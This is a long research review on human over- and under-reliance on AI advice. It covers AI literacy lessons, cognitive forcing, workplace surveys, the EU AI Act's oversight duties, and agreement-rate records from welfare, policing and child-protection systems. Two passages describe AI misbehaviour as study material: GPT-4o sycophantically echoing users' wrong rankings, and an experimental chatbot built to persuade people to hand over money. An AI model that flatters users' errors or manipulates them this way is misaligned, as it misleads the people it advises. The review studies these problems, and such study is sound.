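Before ChatGPT existed, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examined whether lessons in machine learning change how much lay people rely on a model. In an experiment Chiang and Yin had published a year earlier, over-reliance fell significantly after participants read a short text warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

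Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite both results, but their own experiment had a different result. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of secondary school to two groups. Both groups read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. One group also read about how the model predicts text, its main limitations (with screenshots of real mistakes) and how to use it wisely. This group read for an average of 4.3 minutes, and the other for 0.9 minutes.

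The students then worked through eight math puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, students said whether they would use ChatGPT's answer, and if not, they chose from four other options.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (wrong answers accepted) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Under-reliance (right answers rejected) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
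| Appropriate reliance (all eight puzzles) | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The fall in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.025). If ChatGPT had been right nine times out of ten rather than half the time, the same two changes would have lowered appropriate reliance by about 15 percentage points instead of 5.

The paper's title is stronger than its data justify. With 19 students in one group and 17 in the other, a rough calculation puts the lesson's effect on over-reliance between a fall of 27 points and a rise of 13. The experiment therefore found no clear benefit, but it does not rule one out. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds. That rule could only remove people from the trained group and, if anything, should have made the lesson look more effective.

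The measure of under-reliance also could not separate checking good advice from rejecting it. A student who declined ChatGPT's answer could not choose it later, because the researchers had removed it from the remaining options. A student who wanted to work out the puzzle first, and would then have agreed with ChatGPT, was counted as rejecting good advice. At work, a manager who checks a correct recommendation and then accepts it loses only some time. Part of the rise in under-reliance may have been a wish to check, which the lesson was meant to encourage.

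Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times (32%), not much better than guessing among four options. Staff who know their jobs should do better after rejecting bad advice, so a lesson with the same effect on over-reliance could help them more.

The lesson didn't slow students down; both groups took about a minute and a half over each decision. Across all 36 students, those who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over the right answers rejected more of them, so taking longer seems to have been linked to rejecting answers in general. The trained students also rated themselves significantly better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely (3.42 compared with 2.77 on a four-point scale), although the lesson had not measurably reduced their over-reliance.

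Some evidence from professionals suggests a benefit from knowing more about AI. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended than those who were extremely familiar with it. But the result measures agreement with the AI, not specifically with wrong advice. Clinicians familiar with machine learning may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the result doesn't show how training would affect the unfamiliar ones.

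### A workshop with practice

A longer lesson had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 from the same school who did not. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. In small groups, pupils then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

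Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information, but the pupils didn't know that.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
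| Final score (of 20) | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The difference was statistically significant for incomplete prompts but not for complete ones. However, the workshop's effects on the two kinds of prompt did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did the groups' overall ability to tell the prompts apart. The workshop may therefore have made pupils less willing to take a suggestion, rather than better at telling good prompts from bad. The clearest result is for the follow-up questions. Workshop pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, as they should have.

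Pupils in the workshop group seem to have known what to do after rejecting a suggestion. Untrained pupils scored about 4.3 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. This is useful for employers because staff who learn to distrust a draft still need to be able to produce something better.

Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils individually. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test, so they were not in the comparison. If they were weaker or less interested than the rest, the workshop group's scores would be misleadingly high.

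Practice is a more likely explanation than length or content for the difference between the Estonian and French results. The French pupils had tried out answers and corrected them before the test, while the Estonian students had only read about mistakes. One lesson took four minutes and the other two hours, but Morrill and Noetel's text took only five minutes and reduced both kinds of inappropriate reliance. The Estonian and French lessons also had similar content, since both explained how language models work and fail and gave advice on prompting.

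The outcome measures differed even more than the lessons. Puppart and Aru counted how often students accepted a wrong answer, whereas Clerc and colleagues counted how often pupils accepted a poor question and did not report over-reliance or under-reliance on the chatbot's answers. The Estonian students also saw only a screenshot, so they could not ask follow-up questions, which was the skill the French workshop had most clearly taught. Both findings could be correct, because a workshop may get people to question a chatbot more even if a short text does not help them spot a wrong answer when they cannot ask about it.

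In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested another interactive lesson with 274 American adults recruited online. One group played the part of a language model being trained. They chose the next word or the better of two responses, and immediately saw how each choice affected their score. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated reason or choose a particular hotel.

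The lesson lowered the odds that the chatbot succeeded by 42%, although the 95% interval runs from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so lower trust is unlikely to explain the difference. However, resisting persuasion is not the same as rejecting wrong advice. The share of people persuaded was also lower when the chatbot asked for a donation to a children's charity, which is not a mistake to give. A lesson that makes people harder to persuade whatever the merits of the request could increase under-reliance at work, which this experiment did not measure.

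### General lessons and training on a known fault

AI training can be general or focus on a known fault in the system. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, compared general training with training about sycophancy, a language model's tendency to go along with what the user believes. In its simplest form, the model repeats the user's error as advice. A finance manager who tells a chatbot that she suspects a supplier's prices caused an overspend may get an analysis that supports her suspicion, and mistake it for an independent opinion.

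Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their value in imagined survival situations, first alone and then again after discussing them with GPT-4o. They did this twice before training and twice after. Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. One group then learned five general rules for clear prompts. The other learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving personal assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

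After the specific training, the model was much less likely to rank a participant's wrong item in the same position as the participant had (odds ratio 0.26 relative to the group given general rules, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73). But participants' wrong items were as likely as before to appear somewhere in the advice, and their final rankings did not become detectably more accurate. The more of their errors the advice repeated, the worse participants did.

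The paper's abstract overstates the first of these results by describing it as an improvement in the AI's advice. Koyuturk and colleagues report less copying but no effect of training on their score for the quality of advice. On a second measure of copying, the specially trained group started well above the other group, so part of its later fall may have been a return to normal. Training on the fault changed how people used the model, but their decisions stayed about as good as before. Every participant had some AI literacy training, so the experiment cannot show whether either course was better than none.

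*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) gave online participants tutorials based on the patterns a model used to tell deceptive writing from genuine writing. Participants said the training was useful, but that they could not understand why particular words counted as signs of deception. Their trust in the model did not rise significantly, although they trusted its correct predictions more than its wrong ones. A tutorial like this may teach people what a model does without giving them reasons they can apply to new cases.

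Ibrahim and colleagues propose a simpler approach: a plain report on how a model is likely to behave. They point out that benchmark scores mean little to most users, who also tend to generalize wrongly from what they have seen a model do. For a benefits office, the report might say that the system often misreads income from self-employment. This would help officers decide which files to open, as in the earlier example where most errors fell in one recognizable fifth of cases. The proposal has not been tested.

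Users may also need to learn about their own faults. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 people, found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to under-rely on the AI. A report on the system's weaknesses would not correct a manager's mistaken view of her own judgment, but practice cases with answers could, because they show her mistakes as well as the system's. This kind of practice with real failures also produced the best results in the spacecraft simulator. But none of these experiments gave one group a text and another group practice on the same material, so the case for practice over reading depends on comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

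### Changes to the task

An employer can also change how people receive the advice without changing what they know. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI in decisions. Cognitive forcing can mean delaying the advice, asking people to decide before they see it, or withholding the direct recommendation so that they have to work out the answer.

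In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) measured both kinds of inappropriate reliance for three such changes. They randomly assigned 400 American online workers to receive GPT-4o's advice in one of four forms. The first was plain advice with an explanation. The second added a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information. The third highlighted in red or pink the words the model was least certain about. The fourth gave reasons for an answer without stating it. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars.

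The table gives the results for the logic questions. The last two columns, calculated as before, show how appropriate reliance would change, compared with plain advice, if the model were right in 50% or 90% of the cases where it disagreed with the user.

| Form of advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Change if right in 50% | Change if right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | – | – |
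| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | +8.5 points | +5.7 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | +2.0 points | −10.8 points |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 42% | +5.5 points | −5.3 points |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both significantly reduced over-reliance. Under-reliance rose in both groups, but the increases could be due to chance. The negative figures in the last column therefore indicate only what might go wrong with a more accurate model. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice.

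It did not do so for the jars, where leaving the answer unstated had the largest effects, since people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. When any movement toward the model's figure counted as reliance, over-reliance fell from 85% to 57%, but under-reliance rose from 9% to 33%, and both differences were significant. Many participants apparently chose to ignore the advice rather than finish the calculation. None of the three changes made final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

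The reminder to verify did best, which is surprising because the word "Verify" on the screen made no reliable difference in Skitka's flight task. One possible reason is that Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer only four times. The researchers expect people to learn to ignore a message that never changes, and an office worker might see it forty times a day. The result also comes from only two logic questions per person, which is weak evidence for putting a disclaimer on every screen.

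Forcing people to think takes time. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on their first answer. For the jars, this ratio was nearly twice as high with the unstated answer as with plain advice. Highlighting added a smaller but significant amount, and the disclaimer added hardly any. In an office, the extra time recurs with every case. If the benefits officer with 60 applications a day had to spend two minutes on a first judgment of each, that would take two of her eight hours.

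All three changes also lowered people's ratings of how helpful the advice was, and highlighting lowered their ratings of its accuracy and of their own confidence. Staff who find a safeguard unhelpful may look for ways around it, for example by typing anything into the box for their first judgment. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they needed the safeguard, because on the logic questions it rose more after wrong choices about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

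These results come from tasks with a definite answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to writing, where people want to work without interruption. The study tried the gentler approach of telling writers about values the AI may have, and according to the title, they then relied on it less. An employer would care more about whether they dropped bad suggestions or good ones, which lower reliance alone does not show.

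### Judging before seeing the advice

Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered each question before seeing the advice, but people who received plain advice still switched to a wrong answer in 56% of the cases where they could have. Deciding first evidently does not prevent over-reliance, at least when people find the questions very hard (only 36% of their first answers to the logic questions were right). The pay may also have encouraged some switching, because participants could earn a bonus for a correct answer at either stage. Someone who was unsure could therefore improve their chances of earning something by giving two different answers. No group saw the advice straight away, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without deciding first.

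The sycophancy experiment shows a possible drawback of judging first. Its participants also ranked the items alone before consulting the model, and those who began with more wrong items tended to get more wrong items back. An independent first judgment loses much of its value if the user shares it with a system that tends to agree with her. An employer who wants staff to decide first might therefore have them record the decision where the model has no access to it, and then ask the model a neutral question. One of the five strategies that Koyuturk and colleagues taught, leaving personal assumptions out of the prompt, applies the same idea, but they did not test it separately.

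### Training and a task change in the same experiment

Skitka's second flight experiment combined training with a change to the task by varying both the warning about automation bias and the on-screen prompt to verify. *Knowing About Knowing* likewise tested a tutorial on the AI's fallibility alongside explanations of its advice.

The newer experiments with language models varied either the training or the task. Puppart and Aru, Clerc and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues varied the lesson. Koyuturk and colleagues varied the type of training, and all their participants made their own judgment before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues changed the form of the advice without training anyone. The traffic-light trial added a signal for physicians who had all taken a course. None of these experiments shows whether trained people still benefit from having to judge first, or whether a course adds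 anything when the task already requires people to judge first.

There is some reason to expect training and changes to the task to work better together. Several students in the spacecraft simulator opened every reading they needed and still missed the error. Cognitive forcing can make people check the evidence, and practice might teach them to recognise a wrong answer. But the Estonian lesson increased under-reliance, as did leaving the answer unstated in the jar task. If those effects added up, staff using an accurate system could make more mistakes than before and take longer on each case. Testing this would require four groups of staff (neither measure, training alone, the task change alone, and both), a realistic share of correct advice, and a record of the time spent on each case.

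## Surveys and laws: who is trained, what is required and who defers

Training experiments are usually small, so employers and legislators often turn to surveys. Surveys cover far more people and can show how much training staff get. They are weaker evidence on whether training works, because people who know a lot about AI usually differ from the rest in other ways too.

### AI knowledge and the willingness to switch

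*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest survey experiment on this subject, found that deference to AI does not fall steadily as people learn more about AI. The study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

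They also scored each person's background in AI. The score combined a two-question quiz (knowledge), how much the person had heard or read about AI (familiarity), and whether they had programmed or knowingly used AI applications (experience). The table gives the estimated share of people at each level who switched answers after the AI's advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
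| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise and fall to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot recognize its limits.

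The data don't establish that a short course is dangerous, even though it could move staff from the wary end of the curve to the top. Switching includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so more of it doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance. Among participants who did badly in the practice rounds, knowing more about AI went with better use of its advice. About half of the relevant changes were improvements among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with a lot.

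There is also little data at the top end of the curve. Only 25 of the 9,000 or so participants answered both quiz questions correctly. For the combined score *x*, which can run from 0 to 1, the published model adds

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

to the log-odds of switching (a scale that statisticians use to model probabilities). This expression peaks at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42, but three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. In the model, then, most people were still on the rising part of the curve. The 16% in the last row corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At about 0.9, the highest score in the sample, the same formula gives roughly 19%. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the middle of the sample, so the position of the peak depends on the method of analysis.

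Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. Participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn the basics of AI and how to work with it (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

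Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education may explain the gap, although they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their results cast some doubt on whether AI instruction contributed. The cadets scored much higher on AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25), but a person's score did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

Effort is another possible explanation. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. Some members of the public may not have understood the task or cared about it. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of effort. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the study included no cadets who had missed the AI instruction.

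The study does not settle whether the cadets were also more likely than the public to reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. They also seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people would produce about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind, close to the 1,592 the researchers counted. If rounds with agreement were included, a participant who was right from the start and kept her answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

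### Confidence and critical thinking

AI literacy might also make people overconfident. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), participants solved logic problems with ChatGPT and estimated their scores. They tended to overestimate, and those with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Misjudging a score is different from accepting a wrong answer, but people who think they have done well have less reason to check their answers.

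For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of their AI use. All of the workers used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). The survey found a similar link with confidence: workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

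These are people's own accounts of their thinking, which can be wrong, as with the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared. It is also unclear whether trust is the cause of less checking. Trust in the tool may lead people to check less, but people may also trust it most on routine tasks where it has worked well and checking would gain them little.

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin measured the quality of people's work instead. They asked 523 early-career professionals to complete business tasks with an AI agent. IADS's *Why some junior employees work well with AI*, a summary of the study, divides them into three groups:

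- 50.1% produced better work than the AI did alone. They framed the problem clearly, challenged the AI's assumptions and refined its results.
- 25.8% produced work about as good as the AI's, because they accepted its output with little scrutiny.
- 24.1% produced worse work than the AI did alone, often because their criticisms did not improve it.

The employees who fell short had scored as high on critical thinking, domain knowledge and AI literacy as those who did best, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. They often pursued irrelevant issues or steered the AI in the wrong direction. On average, they would have done better to submit the AI's work unchanged, so questioning an AI is not enough if the person cannot tell which parts are wrong.

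KPMG's *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* (2026) describes employees with "nearly identical knowledge and skill" who produced very different results. The study is a good reason not to use a literacy score to decide who can safely supervise an AI system, but it doesn't show that literacy is useless. When everyone's literacy is about the same, it cannot explain much of the difference between them, and a group that included complete beginners might have shown a stronger link. KPMG also advises companies on AI, and the study compared finished work with the AI's own rather than measuring how often people followed wrong advice.

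### Why correlations cannot show that training works

A simple example shows how a survey could make a useless course look effective. Suppose half of an employer's staff are careful and follow 20% of wrong advice, while the other half are hasty and follow 60%. The employer offers an optional course that has no effect at all. If 80% of the careful staff take it but only 20% of the hasty staff do, then

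over-reliance among those who took it = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%,

over-reliance among those who did not = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52%.

A survey would find that trained staff followed wrong advice about half as often as untrained staff, although nobody had learned anything.

The error can also go the other way, making trained staff look worse than untrained staff even though the course worked. Suppose managers send mostly hasty staff on a better course that lowers each person's over-reliance rate by 10 percentage points. If hasty people make up 80% of those trained and 20% of the rest, the trained group's rate falls from 52% to 42%, but the untrained group's rate is only 28%.

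Statistical adjustment can remove some of this distortion, but only for differences researchers have measured. Carefulness and interest in technology are both hard to measure, and interest in technology may lead people both to learn about AI and to rely on it more. The same problem affects Horowitz and Kahn's curve. Each point describes different people, so the curve does not show what would happen if one person's score rose.

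An employer that cannot train everyone at once can avoid this problem cheaply by drawing lots to decide who trains first. It can then give both groups the same cases with planted errors before the second group starts the course.

### How much training staff receive

Many workers who use AI have had little or no training in it, although most of the figures come from organizations with something to sell. In October 2026 O'Reilly, which sells training to companies, published *Employee AI Use Is Moving Faster Than Training and Governance* (2026), a survey of 2,000 UK workers by the polling firm Censuswide. Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, reports that 24% verified the AI's answers and 39% had acted on poor ones. Only 16% had received training related to their role, and 35% had received no training or guidance.

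The 39% probably understates the problem, since people can only report poor answers they later recognized as poor. The 24% is harder to interpret. People may exaggerate how much they check, as managers may have done in the survey on AI "employees". But someone who uses AI to reword emails may have no good reason to verify every answer, so a low figure doesn't necessarily indicate automation bias.

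Another British poll, conducted by YouGov for the software company The Access Group, found even less training. HR Grapevine's *'New territory'* (2026) reports that 44% of employees used AI at work, but only 19% of those users had actively taken training. About 70% said they were simply experimenting. The 19% is compatible with O'Reilly's 35%, because many people who have never taken a course have received some guidance from their employer.

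The Irish Times' *Staff training the key to companies unlocking productivity potential of AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 15,000 employees in 29 countries by EY, a consultancy. Only 12% were getting the training they needed to exploit AI fully in their jobs. The BCG experiment suggests that training with that aim may not help employees catch AI's errors. EY also found that 64% of employees reported more pressure or heavier workloads connected with AI, which leaves them less time to check its output.

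Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* found similar pressure among 2,900 full-time UK workers. 61% felt overwhelmed by the pace of AI development, the same as a year earlier.

None of these figures separates training in how to use a tool from practice at catching its mistakes. If every worker in the O'Reilly survey had taken a course on writing prompts, the 35% would be zero, but over-reliance might be the same.

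### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has three articles about the people who use AI systems. These articles distinguish between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | Now, in a version amended in July 2026 |
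| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 4 nearly stopped placing the main responsibility for AI literacy on organizations, including employers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that responsibility to itself and the member states. According to Aholainen's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament and data protection authorities objected, while the Council, which represents national governments, sided with the Commission.

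The compromise became law through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the AI Act and took effect on 27 July. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support staff AI literacy, but Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level. In practice, they must document their training and awareness programs but need not certify anyone's competence.

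The change is smaller than it may appear. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the old rule as a duty to ensure that staff had sufficient literacy, but the original article required this only "to their best extent". A required level of literacy might also have done little to reduce automation bias, since employers would probably have measured it with a knowledge test. The amended article lets employers choose practice with planted errors, but a slide course could also satisfy it.

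The rules on high-risk systems match the causes of commission errors more closely. High-risk systems include many that employers use to recruit, evaluate, promote and dismiss staff, and some used in education and law enforcement. The Omnibus postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation. Both Mondaq articles describe the duty to appoint competent overseers as continuing, but it is one of the postponed duties. A company that buys a dashboard for ranking job applicants therefore has a general duty now to support its recruiters' AI literacy, but until December 2027 Article 26 does not require it to give them the competence and authority to overrule the dashboard.

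Article 14 names automation bias, but awareness of it is a modest goal, since Skitka's students still often followed wrong directives after being warned about it. Article 26(2) is more promising because it also covers authority and support. A recruiter who knows the ranking is wrong needs permission to depart from it and time to read the applications. But none of the three articles requires an employer to test whether its staff catch wrong advice.

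### Training rules for the military

Governments have made similar commitments about their own armed forces. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) calls on states to train personnel to understand what military AI systems can and cannot do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It covers people who approve the use of these systems as well as those who operate them, including commanders who may never use the software themselves. It sets out what states should do but includes no test of whether the training has worked.

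A United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons went a little further in a provisional text of May 2025, which calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. Detecting it would require measuring how people behave, for example the share of wrong recommendations they follow.

### Can people do what oversight rules expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people have not shown they can provide the oversight these policies rely on. Some of the policies forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". All of them let a government use an algorithm only if a person has some control over the result.

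His first objection is that people are bad at oversight, and that giving them the role by law does not make them able to do it. They follow wrong advice and reject good advice, often in ways that make decisions less accurate or less fair.

The second objection is that if people cannot catch an algorithm's errors, as the first objection holds, requiring human oversight reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without making it any safer. The requirement makes a controversial algorithm easier to adopt because legislators and the public believe that someone will catch its errors. It can also shift blame from the agency that bought the system to the official who approved its output, much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

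Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that case and reject it.

A defender of oversight rules could reply that Green sets too high a standard. A reviewer who catches only half of an algorithm's serious errors may still be well worth having. People can evidently resist wrong advice under some conditions. In the aircraft task, they usually kept their own answer when the AI was wrong, and the students in the spacecraft simulator who had seen the aid fail rarely followed its last false diagnosis. Oversight may also have other purposes, such as letting applicants explain their circumstances to a person.

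This reply is fair but limited, because people in both experiments could check the advice easily, and an official with a caseload and a long file cannot. A reviewer who catches half of the errors also helps only if she does not reject too many correct recommendations, and if the agency does not use her presence to justify buying a worse algorithm than it otherwise would.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, which improves on the many older policies that only required a human to be involved. This is a partial reply to Green, because a deployer can meet the training requirement without showing that trained overseers perform better than untrained ones, which is the evidence he wants to see first. His argument leaves open whether training works, but it implies that a legislature should not treat training as a safeguard until someone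 has tested it on the kind of staff and system in question.

### Legislators and senior officials

The people who write and approve these rules may also be prone to automation bias. None of the training experiments described so far tested a course on legislators or senior officials, and the Dutch civil servants who chose which teacher to let go received no training. In an earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn asked American local officials in 2021 about their attitudes to the adoption of AI.

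Results from the general public may not apply to managers and frontline staff. Horowitz and Kahn defended using a public sample partly by arguing that elites do not yet have decades of experience with AI that would make them decide differently. They also saw no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently from anyone else. The West Point study weakens the second assumption, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers, who may differ from cadets in age, experience and training.

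A minister or committee chair is more likely to receive automated advice through an adviser's briefing than as a score or an alert, which she rarely sees. The adviser may have used a language model to summarize the evidence, and the briefing may not mention it, so she may not know there is any AI output to question. Training her to question it would do little unless her advisers also told her which parts of the briefing came from a model and which of those they had checked against the original documents.

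## Records of algorithms in use in child protection, courts and policing

Surveys and legal duties do not show what officials do with a score when they decide about a real family or defendant. Agencies record thousands of these decisions, but the figure they report most often is the rate at which staff agreed with the system, which is easy to misread.

### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and staff agree with it 95% of the time. The 50 recommendations they rejected could be the 50 wrong ones, or they could all have been right, which would mean staff missed every error.

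| | Staff catch every error | Staff catch no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 950) | 950 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 50) | 0 | 50 |
| Agreement with the aid | 95% | 95% |
| Over-reliance | 0% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 5.3% |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 1,000 | 900 |

An agreement rate alone therefore cannot show automation bias.

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The Eticas Foundation's external audit of the system (2022) reported that officers kept its risk level in 95% of cases. This figure is consistent with both columns of the table, though critics often cite it as a sign that officers defer to the software. Officers could also raise the level but not lower it, so those who thought a rating too high were counted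 as agreeing.

From 2014 to 2019, job centers in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases.

Such a figure becomes informative once the aid's error rate is known. If *g* is the agreement rate and *e* the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

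over-reliance ≥ (*g* − (1 − *e*)) / *e*.

Clerks kept 99.42% of the profiles assigned by the Polish software. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, clerks must have followed at least (0.9942 − 0.95) / 0.05 ≈ 88% of the errors, even if every change they made corrected one. Officers kept 95% of VioGén's ratings, so they could have corrected every error if 5% of the ratings were wrong, but must have followed at least three quarters of the errors if 20% were wrong. Nobody has an error rate for the Polish profiles, since that would require knowing which kind of help would have suited each person best. Even a proven figure of 88% would not show whether clerks followed the errors because of automation bias or because they deferred under pressure.

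Staff don't always follow such systems. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment program for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, but this is evidence of good judgment only if the suggestions they ignored were bad.

### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

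A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers identify cases in which the advice was wrong, which is not possible with most workplace records.

Since August 2016, staff on Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses records of a family's past contact with child welfare, the justice system and other public services to give each referral a score from 1 to 20. Call screeners then recommend whether to "screen in" the referral for investigation. If the score for predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and only a supervisor could approve closing the referral without an investigation. State law already required investigation of the most serious allegations, so researchers studied only referrals where staff had a choice.

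For more than two years, the software wrongly read some items in a family's history as zero. The score on the screen was often too low and sometimes too high. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in a separate system. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analyzed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's launch and compared the scores that staff saw with scores recalculated from correct data.

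Screeners' decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the scores they had seen. Among referrals with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The investigators who visited these families agreed with the screeners' choices, accepting more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest.

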